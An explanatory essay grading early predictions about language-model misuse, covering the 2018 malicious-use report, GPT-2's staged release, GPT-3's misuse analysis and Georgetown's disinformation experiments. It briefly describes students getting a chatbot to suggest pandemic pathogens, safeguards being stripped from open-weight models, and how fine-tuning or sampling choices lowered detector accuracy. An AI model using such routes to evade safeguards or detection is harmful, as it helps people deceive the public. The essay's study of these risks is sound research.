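# How well early predictions of AI misuse and capability trajectories held up

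## What counts as misuse and how a forecast is scored

Since 2018, researchers and AI companies have warned that people would use language models, programs that write text, for disinformation, spam, fraud and phishing (deceptive messages meant to get a click, a password or money). Over the same period, forecasters predicted how fast these programs would improve. Enough time has passed to grade many of these predictions, but grading them takes some care because many of the warnings included no date or number, and people who misuse a model seldom announce it.

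### What a user could do with each model

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how a language model learns to predict text. The model takes in a text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. Training then adjusts the model so that the actual next word becomes more probable in similar contexts. A model that predicts well can also write, by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. It can also answer questions, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

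OpenAI's early models differed mostly in scale. According to Bowman, training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the original GPT, with nearly the same design. But a model's usefulness to someone hoping to misuse it depended on how much work it left for that person to do.

In 2019, GPT-2 left much of the work to the user, who typed an opening for the model to continue. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that a good sample took a few tries, and that even on topics common in the training data, only about half the samples were reasonable. GPT-3 removed much of this work in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could describe a task in plain words, or put a few dozen worked examples before the request, and get usable results without retraining the model. A hundred pages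 of output cost a few cents in electricity. But users had to request access from OpenAI, which offered the model through an API and kept it on its own computers, where it could monitor use (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and a million people tried it within five days. OpenAI made it free at first and built it for conversation, so a user could ask for something, complain about the result and ask again (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI also trained it to refuse some requests.

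By 2026, users can delegate errands as well as writing to AI agents, which are systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, for instance by running code, searching the web or buying things. One measure of their progress is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this at a few seconds in 2019 and about 2.5 hours in 2025, and it has kept rising since. The shift to agents matters when reading old predictions, because someone who warned in 2019 that models could automate phishing had in mind a machine that drafts emails, whereas an agent can also research the target and answer the replies.

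### Malicious use and non-malicious misuse

Misuse is any use of a model that breaks a rule or harms someone, whatever the user's motive. Malicious use is misuse intended to harm its target, as when a criminal has a model write an email posing as the victim's bank. In non-malicious misuse, people want to save time or make money and don't mean to harm anyone. The standard example is a student who hands in a generated essay. The distinction comes from a 2023 essay, *The LLaMA is out of the bag*.

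Both malicious and non-malicious misuse can be motivated by money. A fraudster wants it, and so does a website owner who publishes AI-generated articles to sell advertising. The fraudster's gain is the victim's loss, whereas the website owner would be happy for every reader to be satisfied. Non-malicious misuse can still cause harm. When the technology news site CNET published AI-generated investment advice full of errors, a reader who followed it could have lost money, even though no one at CNET wanted that.

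Other writers define misuse differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to deliberate harm, which excludes the student. Brown and colleagues list fraudulent academic essays alongside phishing and spam. Given the same facts, a forecast that misuse would stay rare might therefore hold up under the narrow definition and fail badly under the broad one.

### Four kinds of prediction

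The loosest kind of prediction is a list of possible harms. In 2020 Brown and colleagues wrote that language models could augment any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text, and gave six examples: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the invented stories that con artists use to win trust. This claim is almost impossible to disprove, because even if nobody had ever written a phishing email with a model, it would still be true that somebody could have. OpenAI's GPT-2 list was even harder to disprove, since it allowed for applications that nobody could yet anticipate.

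A list of possible misuses can be judged by what it leaves out and what it puts first. Omissions matter because researchers test for the harms that someone has thought of. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives an example from the 1980s, when American government analysts worried that the Soviets would break into US networks if the source code for encryption became public. The analysts were right that encryption would be misused, but the Soviets did not break in. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide what they were doing.

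A ranking of harms by concern can more easily be wrong, because it fails if a harm near the bottom turns out larger than one near the top. Judging that requires an agreed measure of size. Cheating might lead by number of cases and fraud by money lost, and a single terrorist attack could outweigh both. Many rankings are also implicit. Brown and colleagues attached no meaning to the order of their six examples, but they tested whether readers could tell generated news articles from real ones, and they monitored forums where people discussed misinformation, malware and computer fraud. They describe no comparable check on student essays. Effort of this kind is probably a better guide to what worried people than the order in which they listed harms.

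A claim that something will happen by the end of a given year is wrong if the year ends and it has not happened. It helps to record how far off the date was, since a forecaster whose date was a year too early understood more than one who predicted something that never came. An undated claim can come true, but no amount of waiting can refute it. For example, Brown and colleagues suspected that researchers would "eventually" build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more. Their judgement that the threat from low- and mid-skilled actors was "not immediate" was riskier, because a successful campaign the following month would have counted against it.

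Dates do not help much if the predicted event is vague. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what exactly people use the system for, who does it and how often. A prediction can be right on one of these points and wrong on the others. They also separate three questions that warnings often combine: whether a system can do the harmful thing, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. In one experiment they describe, researchers posed as constituents and sent human-written and machine-written letters to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the machine-written letters only slightly less often. This is good evidence of how well the system writes such letters, but it does not show whether anyone uses it that way.

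The last kind of prediction is a probability. A single outcome can't prove it wrong unless the forecaster says 0% or 100%, so it has to be tested differently.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters consider whether a court will convict someone next year of a particular new kind of AI-assisted fraud. One says 10%, the other 40%, and the conviction comes. Their scores are

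(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36.

Both forecasters thought the event would probably not happen, but the second was less wrong. Had there been no conviction, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16, and the first forecaster would have scored better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions.

Squaring the gap has a useful effect, which is to make honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

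q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten, and those they call 40% likely about four times in ten. One event is not enough to judge this. The conviction in the example favours the second forecaster, because it was four times as probable if the right figure was 40% as it was if the right figure was 10%, but things with a 10% chance do happen. Ten independent events would give much stronger evidence. The chance that none of them happened would be 35% if each had a 10% chance, but only 0.6% if each had a 40% chance.

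That calculation assumes that the events are independent, but the events in AI forecasts seldom are. If models improve faster than people expect, forecasts on a dozen different benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) can all miss in the same direction, which is closer to one mistake about the pace of progress than to twelve separate mistakes.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If 30% of the events in some set happen, a person who says 30% each time is perfectly calibrated and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, even with no idea which events will happen. It therefore makes sense to compare forecasters with a simple baseline like this one. Even the Brier score is of little help for very rare events, which are the subject of some of the gravest warnings about misuse. When such an event doesn't happen, the scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than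 0.0001.

People who issue warnings may also have reasons to overstate small chances, as weather forecasters do. The Weather Channel has admitted to a "wet bias", under which it may report a 5% chance of rain as 20%, because viewers find a forecast more useful if it errs towards predicting rain. The same reasoning can apply to warnings about fraud or propaganda. If the harm would be serious and precautions impose little burden, it may be sensible to raise the alarm at a 10% chance. Nine years out of ten without the harm would not show that such a warning was foolish, though they would count against a forecast that the harm was likely.

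### Why misuse forecasts are hard to grade

Counts of misuse leave out cases that nobody detects or reports. A propagandist whose posts pass for those of ordinary citizens does not appear in the statistics, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Goldstein and Sastry add that conclusions drawn from known cases will be biased if the undetected cases differ systematically from them. Investigators may well catch mostly the clumsy operators. *The LLaMA is out of the bag* discusses a question from Matt Salganik, a colleague of its writers, about whether malicious users might simply be harder to spot than cheating students. It considers this implausible because software for detecting generated text works fairly well in bulk. That argument applies better to public posts than to private emails, which outsiders can rarely collect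 in bulk.

A lack of reported cases is still evidence that misuse is not happening, and it is stronger evidence when misuse is more likely to be detected and reported. Suppose a wave of machine-written fraud would have a 90% chance of coming to light within a year. A year without reports then cuts the odds that such a wave is under way to a tenth of what they were. If the chance were only 10%, a year without reports would barely change the odds. Better detection causes the opposite problem, because reported cases can rise while the amount of misuse stays the same.

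Countermeasures can make a true warning look false. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in the same announcement that listed its possible misuses, so a lack of GPT-2 propaganda in the following weeks was only weak evidence against the warning. Companies that run models on their own servers now look for and block malicious users. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no novice makes one, the safeguards may have worked, or the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work may have been enough to prevent it.

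The claim that safeguards prevented a predicted harm could be used to excuse any failed warning. Open-weight models provide a partial check, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's supervision. Account bans don't stop people from using these models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. If a harm stays rare after equally capable open-weight models have been available for some time, developers' restrictions cannot explain much of that rarity, though other defences, such as spam filters and bank checks, might still have helped.

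People sent phishing emails, bought essays and ran propaganda campaigns long before 2019, so the number of frauds that involve a language model does not measure the damage that language models do. For example, a country might have 1,000 phishing frauds one year and 1,200 the next, with criminals using a model in 600 of the 1,200. If the existing trend would have brought the total to 1,150 anyway, the models added at most 50 frauds, and the other 550 would have happened without them.

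Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added harm marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their method in six steps. The analyst identifies a specific threat, then asks how large the risk and how good the defences would be without the model. The analyst next looks for evidence that the model adds risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues assessed earlier studies with this method, they often found the evidence incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increased risk.

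In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. The result attracted attention from policymakers and the press, but as Goldstein and Sastry point out, nobody had checked whether the students could have found as much with Google. Later studies that did make a comparison had less clear-cut results. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

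## 2018 to 2019: the first warnings and the staged release of GPT-2

### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to cause harm. A 26-author report followed a year later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered only technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that was plausible within the next five years. Its warnings therefore covered the period up to roughly early 2023.

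Brundage and colleagues predicted that, unless defences kept up, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Existing threats would expand because a trained AI system can often do a task more cheaply than a person can, and its owner can run many copies. More people could then afford a given attack, existing attackers could attack more often, and more victims would be worth the effort. New threats would come from AI doing things that people can hardly do at all, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly, and from flaws in the AI systems that victims themselves used. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

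Phishing illustrates the argument. Generic phishing messages rarely succeed, but they are profitable because they cost almost nothing to send and criminals send so many. Spear phishing, in which the message is tailored to one person, works much better, but someone has to pick the target, find out who their friends and colleagues are, and write a message that fits. If software could do part of this work, criminals could send tailored messages in bulk, perhaps without speaking the victim's language. There was already some evidence for this. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had built a system that wrote tweets to match a user's interests, and many users clicked on the links. Brundage and colleagues said that spear phishing might therefore grow relative to other phishing. This prediction can be checked, although useful measurements only came after 2022.

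"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described propaganda campaigns that would send personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and software that would write fake news much as existing software wrote routine sports and financial reports. It also described how someone could flood a channel with false or merely distracting text, making real information hard to find. The paper was more cautious about the effects of propaganda, and called it unclear how far political bots succeeded in shaping public opinion. Its forecast was mainly about how much propaganda people could produce, so it could prove correct even if no voters changed their minds.

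Brundage and colleagues cautioned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might not be possible within five years. They also cited a bolder prediction from a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, where 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. This prediction had a deadline but was still hard to check, because an investigator who finds a successful phishing campaign may not be able to tell whether AI, a person or a simple script did the work. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and their own predictions about hacking became testable only later.

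*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* does not cover student cheating, mostly because of its scope. It defines malicious use as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which excludes non-malicious misuse. This left such misuse out of an influential early attempt to map the misuse of AI, but the omission was not a forecast that it would be rare.

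*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also asked whether AI researchers should go on publishing everything. It suggested assessing the risks of some work before publication, and considered delaying some results or licensing access to them centrally. It warned against using misuse as an excuse for unnecessary secrecy, and added that secrecy might not work for long because outsiders reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Three of its authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, soon had to apply these ideas at OpenAI.

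### The announcement of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It gave no dates or probabilities for them.

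OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code, all of which AI researchers usually shared at the time. The company called its decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what such models might lead to. OpenAI promised to say more in six months.

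The release of GPT-2 became a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions of a model first while watching for harm. The February version had 124 million parameters, and in May OpenAI released one with 355 million. It judged the May version riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many groups could already train something similar. It also published a large collection of text generated by all four versions, so that others could study how to recognise such text, and gave selected partners private access to the two largest versions.

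The 774-million-parameter version followed in August, with a report on what OpenAI had learned. In November, OpenAI released the full model and updated the report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

By then, withholding the model could have achieved little. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later reported in an *Addendum* that his copy performed significantly worse than the original. Two researchers linked to Brown University did publish a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. Other organisations had released even larger language models since the summer. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could now replicate GPT-2 whatever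 OpenAI did. According to its announcement, OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

### Watching for misuse

During these nine months, OpenAI looked for signs that anyone was preparing to misuse the model. It divided potential attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was competent programmers who could build something like a tool for posting spam. The top tier was advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

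OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation to suggest that anyone had gone beyond discussion. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the announcement had caused it. If so, OpenAI's warning briefly drew attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent, though only among people who were unlikely to be able to carry it out.

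Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from the lower tiers was less immediate than they had thought. The monitoring supports this reasonably well, because amateurs tend to ask for help and share their tools in places where outsiders can see them. It is much weaker evidence about states and organised criminals, who don't plan operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, and admitted that it could not devote significant resources to the top tier.

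The monitoring ended before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners had the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it mostly tested whether people would misuse weaker versions. The results could justify the next step in the release, but they couldn't show that the original worry about the full model was mistaken.

### Whether readers believed the text

OpenAI also wanted to know how much more convincing the larger versions were. To test this, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first had the model continue a real *New York Times* article, then selected the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles.

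Picking the best stories by hand shows what a patient propagandist could do, but it hides the failures that would turn up in a fully automated campaign. So Kreps and McCain ran a second study without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other extraneous text. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

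The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. A story rated 3 out of 4 on every question would score 7, so the full model did fairly well even though no one selected its best outputs.

OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. The gap was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more respondents. They also found that 19 of the full model's 200 readers gave perfect ratings, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Someone who selects the best output before posting it would care more about the top-rated stories than about the average.

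In their comments, many readers noted that a story contradicted itself or cited no sources, and some suspected fake news, but nobody said that a machine might have written it. Others excused the mistakes because the general picture seemed right to them. One reader of a story by the 355-million-parameter version found it credible because it "sounds like something Trump would let happen." Another reader pointed out that the story they read described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

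Kreps and McCain's results were good evidence that GPT-2 could write passable fake news about at least one foreign-policy topic. They did not test whether the stories changed anyone's opinions, or whether using the model would be cheaper for a propagandist than hiring writers.

### Extremist propaganda

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. They collected four sets of texts: manifestos by white supremacist killers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist writings and anarchist writings. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set, continuing its training on that material alone.

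They gave each copy the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and let it continue. They used the last sentence of the output as the next prompt three times, then joined the four pieces into a passage long enough to show whether the model could stick to an ideology.

There is no good way to score ideology directly, so the team looked at the most distinctive words in the output and used software to sort the passages by topic. The vocabulary matched the source texts, and the four groups separated fairly clearly. The white supremacist copy did lapse, attacking Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. This was apparently because one of the manifestos set out arguments against Christianity in order to refute them.

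The experiment made one of the 2018 warnings more concrete by showing that a fairly small collection of texts was enough to produce new propaganda in the same style. However, extremist groups already had plenty of propaganda, and the study did not measure whether the generated passages would recruit anyone.

### Early detectors

If software could reliably recognise generated text, websites could remove fake posts however convincing they were. For its best detector, OpenAI trained another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It classified about 95% of passages correctly when half came from the full GPT-2 and half from people. Accuracy rose with passage length, passing 90% at around 70 words.

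Real websites do not have equal numbers of human-written and machine-written posts. Suppose 1% of a site's posts are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be written by people. OpenAI said 95% accuracy was not high enough to rely on a detector alone.

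Detection accuracy also depended on the rule the user chose for picking each next word, which might allow any word or only the 40 most likely. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on text made with the 40-word rule recognised similar text about 99% of the time, but did little better than guessing on text made without the limit. To get around this, they trained a detector on the full model's output under a third rule, which picks from a larger or smaller set of likely words depending on the context. Its accuracy was between 94% and 97% across all three rules.

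Fine-tuning also made detection harder. The accuracy of a simpler detection method fell to 76% once the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. The Middlebury team tested the detector built into Grover, another group's model for writing and recognising fake news, and found that it performed much worse on their extremist passages. They still thought it useful because it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. They argued that an account would be suspicious if the detector flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts. This works only if false alarms are much rarer than 1%, which their sample was too small to establish.

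In one study that Solaiman and colleagues discuss, untrained readers without help identified generated text 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They reached 72% with a tool that highlighted unexpected words.

### How the forecasts turned out

Solaiman and colleagues ended their report with predictions of their own. None has a date, but enough has happened since to grade them.

- They expected easier tools to widen the pool of people able to misuse language models, and to narrow the gap between unskilled and skilled attackers. The first part was right, and ease of use turned out to matter more than almost anything else in their report.
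- They thought that someone would eventually build a public interface for generating text at scale, and called this a substantial threat whose timing was hard to predict. OpenAI itself began offering such an interface in 2020, although the prediction overlooked that a company running one could also watch for misuse.
- They predicted that larger models would be harder to detect. This held for people reading GPT-3's news articles a year later, but software still worked fairly well on text in bulk in 2023, so it was only partly right.
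- They expected more platforms to need metadata, meaning information about how a text came about, such as how long it took to write, and gave the education system as an example. Schools did face this problem after ChatGPT appeared, so the prediction was good, but it took up part of one sentence.

That last example is the closest anyone at OpenAI came in 2019 to predicting student cheating. The subject got just as little attention outside the company. In *Machine-generated text is about to break the internet*, Rickerby (2019) worried that existing ways of catching spam and fake profiles could become obsolete at once, and that people would automate political attacks on an unprecedented scale. Rickerby mentioned plagiarism only in a question near the end. The title's prediction was years too early, since spam filters and social media survived both the announcement and the release of the full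 model.

Clark, who helped write the original announcement, concluded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that all four malicious uses it listed had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. The harm also seemed less significant, at least up to 2024, than OpenAI had expected. Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been generating low-grade content to make money online, which was not on the list.

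He gave a plausible reason for the mistake, which was that OpenAI's staff had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the same expertise and resources. Hardly any such organisations exist, and most people who might misuse a model needed something as simple to use as ChatGPT. He also regretted that OpenAI had not done more experiments. It had compared generated news with real news, but had no experiment to support the claim about impersonation.

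Clark is a good source on what OpenAI believed in 2019, and he had little reason to exaggerate its errors. But his verdict that the harm was modest is an overall impression, and more evidence has appeared since. The predictions on OpenAI's list held up well, but the list had serious omissions. OpenAI did worst on timing, which mattered most for deciding whether to hold back a model in February 2019.

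### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Academic researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that the only reason to keep it private was to attract media attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. According to a post carried by Zeus News, Anima Anandkumar, another prominent AI researcher, accused OpenAI of using the claim that its model was "too dangerous to release" as clickbait, though OpenAI's announcement did not use that phrase.

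The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to judge from the outside. The announcement did attract publicity, and OpenAI's handling of access invited suspicion. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had. But OpenAI could have enjoyed the attention and still believed its warning. The months of monitoring and outside studies that followed would have been an unusual amount of work for a publicity stunt.

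Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a more substantial case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, like nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, like doctored photographs. Knowing how a bomb works does not protect anyone from the explosion, so societies have to restrict access to bombs. Deception, however, works best on people who don't know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs when few people realised that photographs could be altered. After Photoshop made such editing easy, people became more sceptical, and society came through mostly unharmed. Zhang concluded that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do.

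Two pieces of evidence count against this. Kreps and McCain ran their second study several months after GPT-2 made the news, yet none of the readers who commented seems to have suspected that a machine wrote the text. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that fraudsters still find victims even though most people know about scam emails and Ponzi schemes. Public awareness probably helps more against a faked photograph of a famous person than against a message that appears to come from the recipient's boss.

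Zhang was more accurate about the immediate danger. Zhang argued that none of the samples OpenAI published was good enough for a malicious person to use directly, and the lack of visible misuse over the following months fits that judgement. Zhang also feared that other laboratories might copy OpenAI's secrecy and weaken the habit of sharing code and models, which let researchers build on each other's work and check each other's claims. Outsiders could not fully verify the results for nine months, which was a real but limited harm. Zhang had suggested that if OpenAI really thought the risk serious, it should commit to releasing the model by a specific date in the near future. OpenAI's approach was fairly similar, except that it never promised a date for the full model.

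Supporters of the decision argued that it was worthwhile even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Eric Jang, an AI researcher quoted by Packt Hub, thought it would be worth it even if it only led researchers to start discussing malicious use. Clark said at the time that starting this conversation was part of the aim. On this view, the staged release was a rehearsal, because laboratories should practise caution on a fairly harmless model before they build one for which a mistake would matter. OpenAI made the same case in November, when it hoped that its test case would be useful to developers of "future powerful models".

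This reply is consistent with what the company wrote in February, so it was not just an excuse made up after the harm failed to appear. It also implies that the question is whether anyone learned from the rehearsal, rather than whether people misused GPT-2. There were some signs in 2019 that people did learn from it. Grover's developers also released their model in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that develops and shares language software, decided not to release some of its own models.

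Clark came to suspect that the slow release had backfired by annoying other researchers and giving them a reason to prove OpenAI wrong. He thought fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if the company had simply published it. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 about the GPT-2 release and later attempts to control the spread of AI. He found that academic science was an unreliable basis for such controls. Researchers expect to share their work, and one laboratory's decision to wait achieves little if others go ahead.

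Falling costs would eventually have defeated the policy anyway. Clark cited an estimate that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019, and thought that by 2024 anyone could do it for about $250. Withholding such a model can give people some time to prepare, but it can't keep the technology scarce for long. When OpenAI finished GPT-3 in 2020, it offered the model only through its API instead of repeating the staged release.

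## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the first misuse that was observed

### The misuse section of the GPT-3 paper

In their May 2020 paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues assessed misuse with a method from computer security, in which an analyst lists possible threats and judges the risk of each from its likelihood and the harm it would do. They looked at how people could misuse the model, who might want to, and what incentives they would have.

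Many of the harmful activities listed in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", including "fraudulent academic essay writing", need people who can write well, so a model that writes well could make them easier. GPT-3 wrote well enough that readers could barely tell its news articles from human ones. When they judged whether articles of about 500 words came from a person or from GPT-3, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a deliberately bad model, readers were right 88% of the time.

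Brown and colleagues were less worried about the people who might misuse GPT-3. On the forums that OpenAI had monitored since 2019, they found few experiments and no successful use. They also consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The analysts thought that language models might not yet be worth a large investment, since nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and the subject matter of their output was still hard to control.

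Unreliable output also limited the incentive to misuse the model. Brown and colleagues imagined a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. The bot would save labour, but if it wrote 10,000 posts a day, about 100 would be incoherent, and someone would have to read all 10,000 to find them.

This reasoning works for bots but not for essays. A student needs only one essay, and can read it before handing it in and ask for another if it makes no sense. If Brown and colleagues had studied students as well as propagandists and fraudsters, they might have noticed that unreliability was a much weaker obstacle to cheating than to propaganda. Until ChatGPT appeared, lack of access was a bigger obstacle to cheating than unreliability.

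Outsiders with access soon showed that using GPT-3 required little skill. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writings in 2019. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that GPT-3 no longer needed this training, because it could reproduce an ideology from a few example tweets or forum posts in the prompt. The same year, a college student used GPT-3 to write a blog post with almost no editing. The post reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it.

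### Georgetown's disinformation experiments

*Truth, Lies and Automation* (2021) reports the most thorough early test of GPT-3 as a propaganda tool. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) spent six months on the experiments, using free access from OpenAI. They tried six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, pairing GPT-3 with a person who wrote the prompts and chose or edited the output.

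| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story based on a headline | Good, and more consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A new version of a news article, with a different slant | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Seeding | New material for a conspiracy theory | Easily imitated the style, but the effect on believers is unknown |
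| Wedging | Divisive messages aimed at particular groups | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Arguments meant to change readers' views | Shifted opinions, after people had selected the messages |

GPT-3 did best when the text was short and did not have to be true. In a demonstration described by Infosecurity Magazine (2021), researchers gave it five tweets in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, along with some hashtags and the names of a few states. GPT-3 wrote more tweets in the same style and mentioned Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton who was not named in the prompt.

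Longer texts took more work. GPT-3 often failed to match a newspaper's style when given only one of its headlines. The researchers got better results by fine-tuning GPT-2, the older and much smaller model. Lohn told Breaking Defense that this took a fairly small dataset and half an hour of training (*Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, 2021). Since anyone could download GPT-2 by then, OpenAI's control over GPT-3 did not prevent this misuse.

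To slant a news story, the researchers had to break the job into steps. GPT-3 first reduced an Associated Press article to a few main points. The researchers then slanted the points, and GPT-3 wrote a new article from them. One report on the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol became a sympathetic piece about Donald Trump's disappointment. The researchers used this method on only five articles, and the new versions scored lower for authenticity than the originals.

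In the persuasion test, which made headlines, GPT-3 wrote arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers chose which ones to use. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) gives the sample as 1,171 Americans, though Infosecurity Magazine's figure is around 1,700. Participants found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when they already agreed with the position. In the control group, 22% of people opposed sanctions on China, compared with 40% of those who had just read five messages against sanctions. Messages in favour of sanctions had much less effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

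Five short messages nearly doubled the opposition, which is a large effect, but the conditions favoured persuasion. Many respondents probably had no firm view on sanctions, and they gave their opinions soon after reading one side of the argument. The survey compared GPT-3's arguments with no arguments, so it could not show whether a propagandist would do better with GPT-3 than with a human writer.

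Stanford HAI (2024) describes a later survey experiment that compared six articles from real covert propaganda campaigns with GPT-3 articles on the same topics. American readers found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as the originals. GPT-3's articles were more persuasive when people edited the prompts and picked the best outputs. This supports the Georgetown team's view that GPT-3 was most useful when a competent editor used it.

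### Whether propagandists needed GPT-3

Press coverage of the Georgetown study annoyed some people who thought the research itself was good. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that GPT-3's longer articles were useless and that people had to select heavily even among its tweets. It added that troll farms, which pay people to post under false identities, already knew which messages worked and could copy popular statements from a radical forum if they wanted more text.

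The later persuasion experiment suggests that this judgment of the articles was too harsh. The point about copying is harder to answer, because copied text is free and has already proved popular with its audience. But *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long Stanford survey of large, adaptable AI models, points out that investigators often find disinformation websites by searching for phrases copied from elsewhere. This method would not work on original text from a model.

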